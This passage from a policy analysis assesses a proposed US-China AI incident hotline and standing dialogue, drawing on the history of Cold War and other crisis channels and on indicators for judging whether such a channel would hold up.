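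The clearest sign that a hotline had displaced stricter agreements would be an official responding to calls for limits on AI by saying that the channel already deals with the danger. Other signs would be legislators dropping a bill on reporting AI incidents because they thought the channel had made it unnecessary, or a government withdrawing a proposal on pacing once the channel opened. The statements from 2026 contain nothing of the kind. The closest they come is listing talks as achievements, which shows that officials like to have something to announce, but not that they gave up anything stricter to get it.

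In the United States, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is more likely than the hotline to displace binding rules. Like a law, it would address how companies find and fix safety problems, so a senator who opposes regulation can cite it much more plausibly than a hotline to Beijing.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If reporters there ask about slowing AI development, it will be worth noticing whether the Americans still cite competition with China or have started to mention the channel.

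## What does a hotline do when there is no crisis?

Years may pass between emergencies, and proponents of an AI hotline say much of its benefit comes during that time. They argue that if officials on both sides test the line, send routine messages and meet occasionally, they will know what to do in an emergency, and that the contact is useful even if no emergency comes. This is the proponents' main reply to the record of unanswered calls.

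Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, write that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". This goes further than the usual defence of hotlines, because a habit of talking is supposed to be useful every week, even when there is no crisis. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, makes the usual defence, calling hotlines "an insurance policy worth having", open to misuse but cheap.

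### A standing dialogue

The most developed version comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Elmgren also wrote the narrower proposal for a notification channel with Koh, so the two designs are not independent. The dialogue would

- develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents,
- share information routinely on risks, incidents and each country's own rules,
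- set up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident, and
- hold consultations and reviews after an incident.

Only the notification procedures amount to a hotline. The reviews may be more useful than the notifications for incidents like those of 2026. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out what its agents had done to Hugging Face, which was too late for a warning but early enough for a review.

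Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group. Under it, the governments would add subgroups in phases, on both the military and the civilian side, made up of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Including industry matters because the companies usually have the facts. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as a drone swarm.

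Godek and Elmgren model their design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Their own design is not very narrow, though. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which was broad and led by senior representatives, met every year from 2009 to 2016 and ended when the first Trump administration replaced it with talks that soon lapsed.

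"Habit" here covers four things, each with its own track record. Tests keep the equipment and its operators ready, meetings let officials learn whom to call, joint work produces agreed terms, and routine messages may make an urgent one less alarming.

### Golf, chili and the limits of testing

On 30 August 1963 the Americans tested the hotline to Moscow by sending a sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog, followed by the ten digits, to check every letter and number key. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* records that Moscow's reply, in Russian, showed that the Soviet keys worked too.

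The two ends then settled into a routine that was still going 22 years later (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The Pentagon sent a test message every two hours, and the Soviets sent one back in the hours between. They had agreed to avoid politics, so the Americans sent the rules of golf and an essay on the glories of chili, and Moscow sent thoughts on the inventive genius of the ancients. The American staff also avoided *Winnie the Pooh* because the bear is a symbol of Russia. The rules of golf were hard for the Soviet translators because the Soviets didn't play it, which made them a good test.

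The tests continued through the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 and have now run for 60 years, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. At one message an hour, that is about 526,000 tests. If leaders used the line about 50 times, operators ran roughly ten thousand tests for each real use.

The hourly tests gave the translators constant practice and helped operators detect faults. When a Finnish farmer once ploughed up the cable, the operators would soon have noticed the break. The two governments added satellite links in the 1970s so that one accident could not cut off communication.

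But the tests covered only the part of the system they passed through. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later recalled that when Moscow sent its first message of the Six Day War in June 1967, the duty officer telephoned him because the line ended at the Pentagon. After nearly four years of flawless tests, nobody had connected the line to the White House, and technicians had to improvise a connection while the message waited.

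The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) divides the failures of existing hotlines into political and technical ones. Tests deal with technical failures but do little about political ones. On the Defense Telephone Link, for example, Chinese staff reliably answered the Americans' test calls but went quiet when a call concerned something sensitive.

An AI line could run more demanding tests than sending the rules of golf. One side could send a mock incident report with a list of addresses and times, and the other side's engineers would have to find the matching records. They would be practising the step that took OpenAI and Hugging Face four days in July 2026. In the running example, a government that receives a question is assumed to trace the source in time in a quarter of cases. If drills raised that to half, warnings and questions together would help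 in about 12 crises out of 100, up from about 7.

(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5) × 100 = 11.7

Such a drill would need companies to take part. It would also show each government how good the other is at tracing, and both might decline for that reason.

### Knowing whom to call

The United States and China have tried almost every form of regular contact, and the most encouraging is the oldest, a series of talks between ambassadors. In the 1950s the two countries did not recognise each other, and by some counts President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear attack eight times, but he still agreed to regular talks. The two governments quietly kept them going, and the ambassadors met 136 times between 1955 and 1970, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw. Freeman and McFarland write that the sessions may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but that people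 credit them with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments.

One such moment came in 1962, when Beijing feared that Chiang Kai-shek's forces on Taiwan were about to invade the mainland with American help. In June the American ambassador in Warsaw, John Cabot, told his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan, that the United States would not support an attack. General Milley's call in 2020 gave Beijing a similar assurance. In 1962, though, the Americans could give it to someone they had been meeting for years about other things.

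The talks also lapsed once, in December 1957, after Washington wanted to replace its ambassador with a more junior diplomat. In August 1958 Chinese guns began shelling Quemoy, an island that Chiang's forces held. Beijing offered to resume the talks, and by the middle of September the ambassadors were meeting in Warsaw. This fits the view that Beijing talks when it is worried about escalation, and it suggests that an existing format makes talks easier to restart.

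When the United States and China held talks in Warsaw, they had no embassies in each other's capitals, so cancelling a meeting meant giving up nearly the only direct contact they could have. Today their officials can meet in dozens of settings, so Beijing can cancel several meetings to show displeasure and still have a way to reach Washington.

Contacts are lost as people leave their jobs, and Freeman and McFarland note that turnover on the Chinese side has been dramatic recently. Track 2 participants, who helped in 2020, tend to stay longer because elections don't remove them. Freeman and McFarland think one such group, formerly called the Sanya Dialogue and made up of retired senior commanders from the two armed forces, could help calm a crisis.

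The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run such a dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The teams met in third countries, and by video during the pandemic. The dialogue was still going in January 2025, so it outlasted both the freeze in military contacts that followed Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and a change of American president.

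The official talks on AI did worse, stopping after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but that they did not seem particularly interested. Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the unofficial dialogue, finds the long gap that followed remarkable.

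Washington let this habit lapse, although sceptics usually blame Beijing for broken habits. It has also weakened institutions that hosted unofficial contact, such as the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace. A standing AI dialogue would need to survive political changes in both capitals.

### Terms that stay agreed

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams discovered early on that they had no shared definitions for key AI terms, which kept each side from understanding the other's views precisely. Brookings (2025) describes how they developed a joint glossary, which they published in August 2024. That was almost five years after the dialogue began, though the teams also worked on other things and the pandemic disrupted the dialogue.

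Governments would probably need longer to agree on a list that binds officials. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two sides lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. Officials could still start from the scholars' glossary and the reporting templates that Karson and Koh recommend.

Regular exchanges build contacts and practice, which fade during a diplomatic freeze, and agreed terms, which nobody can suspend. If Beijing cancelled all its meetings with American officials tomorrow, a duty officer who received a notice marked "loss of control, still spreading" could still look up what the words meant. So it makes sense to spend the first meetings on definitions and formats, even though they make dull announcements.

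Two officials can agree on what every term in a glossary means and still disagree about how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other about it.

### Twenty-five thousand notices

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 and opened in 1988, carry routine messages between Washington and Moscow, such as launch notices and other treaty paperwork. The State Department counted more than 25,000 notifications under a single treaty, New START, from February 2011 to early 2023, or five or six a day. Most were about things like a missile moving from one base to another.

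In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended New START and soon stopped sending the notices the treaty required. The United States stopped sending its own that June. But both governments said they would keep announcing launches of long-range ballistic missiles under a separate 1988 agreement.

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that Russia had given notice shortly beforehand through the nuclear risk reduction channel. The Kremlin said the warning was automatic and came 30 minutes before the launch. American officers therefore knew something about the new missile before it flew. They received the notice in a familiar format from an office they already dealt with, at a time when Russian and American leaders were barely speaking.

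This is the best evidence for the claim that routine makes an urgent message less alarming. A duty officer who has read hundreds of notices from the same desk can recognise the format and knows that earlier notices were true. A reputation for honesty also depends on frequent, low-stakes dealings, which small notices provide.

Routine use also has drawbacks. During the Carter administration, Moscow asked Washington to stop sending routine communications over the leaders' hotline, presumably because a message there should mean that something serious has happened. After 1988 the two governments had separate channels for forms and for emergencies between leaders. An AI hotline that carried both could bury urgent notices among routine ones, although a simple priority mark would do much to prevent this. A government could also use the trust it had built through many honest notices about minor matters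 to deceive the other side about something important.

Ideally, accidents would be too rare to keep an AI hotline in weekly use. Between accidents, the governments could exchange notices of planned tests, changes of contact details and summaries of flaws they had already repaired. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep their channel "operationally warm".

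### When the routine stops

Sceptics answer that China has suspended routine contacts in the very crises they were supposed to ease. The clearest case is the maritime consultations, which Godek and Elmgren use as their model. Beijing halted them in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit and resumed them only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. During those 20 months, which included the balloon crisis of February 2023, American and Chinese ships and aircraft kept meeting near Taiwan while the talks meant to address such encounters were suspended.

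Some newspapers reported that Beijing suspended the defence hotline in those months. Karson and Koh write that Beijing never formally did so, but that cancelling the military dialogues around it made the line "effectively unusable". If they are right, proponents can cite the episode as support for the habit argument, which predicts that a line is worthless without regular contact around it, while sceptics can point out that Beijing was able to disable the line without formally suspending it.

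In the calculation above, drills raised the number of crises in which the line helps from about 7 in 100 to about 12. If Beijing froze all contact in half of the crises, and the line failed in those crises too, the number would drop to about 6, and the gain from the drills would be gone. With the same freeze, a line without drills would help in fewer than 4.

The consultations have resumed, however. The two militaries have held them twice a year since April 2024, and in 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times reports that in Shanghai they reviewed a year's use of their rules for encounters at sea and in the air and settled the topics for 2027. The American delegation came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the air force, the coast guard and the Pentagon, so it included people who deal with such encounters. The Shanghai meeting took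 place in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, while the two governments were quarrelling over chips. This is some evidence that the consultations can survive a trade dispute, but a dispute over Taiwan would be a much harder test.

### Which routines survived

India and Pakistan have kept up routine contact more reliably than any other pair of rivals. They agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these facilities every 1 January since 1992. They did so in 2002, when their armies were massed on the border after an attack on India's parliament, and in 2026, less than eight months after four days of fighting with missiles and drones.

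The lists are modest. Neither government publishes its list, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant out of the first exchange. But the two armies' operations staffs also speak by telephone every Tuesday, and on 10 May 2025 the heads of those staffs used that line to agree on a ceasefire. American officials were pressing both governments, so the call did not end the fighting by itself, but once both sides were ready to stop, the line let the officers who had to give the orders talk within hours.

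| Routine | Who carries it out | What happened when relations broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow test messages, since 1963 | Military operators | Continued |
| Washington–Moscow launch notices, since 1988 | Duty officers | Continued after Russia suspended New START |
| New START notices, 2011–2023 | The same duty officers | Stopped in 2023 |
| India–Pakistan nuclear lists, since 1992 | Diplomats | Continued through every crisis |
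| US–China ambassadorial talks, 1955–1970 | Ambassadors | Lapsed in 1957, resumed during the crisis of 1958 |
| US–China maritime consultations, since 1998 | Naval and air officers | Stopped for 20 months |
| Official US–China AI talks, 2024 | Diplomats and technical officials | No second meeting for more than two years |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI, since 2019 | Scholars and former officials | Continued |

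Most of the routines that lasted are narrow in scope, run by technical staff and useful to both sides. But narrow scope and technical staff did not protect the New START notices or the maritime consultations. The notices were very narrow, and the officers who sent them worked at the same desks as those who sent the launch notices. The consultations are narrow too, and operational people attend them.

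Mutual benefit explains more, though it is easy to apply after the fact to whatever survived. A better test is what a government loses in the first month after it stops taking part. If Russia stopped announcing launches, American radar crews would see an unexplained missile, and Russia would be the target if they mistook it for an attack. Stopping the New START notices hurt Russia much less and made a political point. Beijing also lost little at first when it cancelled the maritime talks, since it thinks much of the American activity they cover should not be happening at all.

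Publicity also seems to matter. Newspapers report a cancelled meeting, but hardly anyone would notice if Chinese operators stopped answering tests, so stopping would send no useful message. A researcher interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology says that China prefers private bilateral channels for substance and multilateral forums for publicity, which is consistent with this. Eight cases from three pairs of countries are too few to establish any of this firmly.

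The Chinese maritime specialist Hu Bo holds that unequal powers cannot be as open with each other as Washington and Moscow were. The cases count against this argument, since Pakistan is much weaker than India in conventional forces but has still handed over its list every year.

For the AI line, this suggests keeping the text link separate from the dialogue. Karson and Koh lean the other way, suggesting that notification may belong within or closely alongside the dialogue, which would save money and give the technical staff an institutional base. But if the link is an item on the dialogue's agenda, Beijing closes both when it cancels a meeting over Taiwan. A separate link with its own staff and short agreement would have a better chance of staying open even if Beijing suspended the dialogue in protest.

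### What an outsider could check

Officials will call the line a success whatever happens to it, and most of the messages will be secret. An outsider could still use four signs to judge whether the governments were getting into the habit of using it, without either one revealing what it had sent.

| Indicator | Good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests held | Daily, from both ends, including weekends and holidays | Operators can answer every test while nobody senior reads the line |
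| Time to acknowledge | Minutes, for messages sent without warning | Equipment can send a receipt in seconds when no person has looked |
| Routine messages sent | A steady flow in both directions | Either side can pad the count with trivial notices |
| Meetings kept during a dispute | A session goes ahead within weeks of new sanctions or an arms sale to Taiwan | The two sides may attend only to exchange complaints |

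The governments would have to publish totals, as the State Department did for New START notifications without disclosing their contents. China's defence ministry already numbers the meetings of the crisis communications working group. The slowest acknowledgement in a quarter is more informative than the average, because an emergency can come when replies are slowest.

Some of these indicators are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose an observer thinks the line is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile. Answering tests is easy, so suppose also that a sturdy line has a 95 per cent chance of passing every test in a month and a fragile one has an 85 per cent chance. A perfect month then raises the observer's estimate that the line is sturdy only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

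0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 0.53

A serious dispute separates sturdy lines from fragile ones much better than test messages do. If a sturdy line keeps working in nine disputes out of ten and a fragile line in three out of ten, surviving one dispute raises the chance that a line is sturdy from 50 to 75 per cent, and surviving a second raises it to 90. These percentages are invented, but with any reasonable ones an observer would learn more from a line's first serious dispute than from several years of punctual test messages.

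The wait may be short, because the dialogue session due in November 2026 fell during the dispute over chips. If it took place on time, it would count as the first meeting kept during a dispute.
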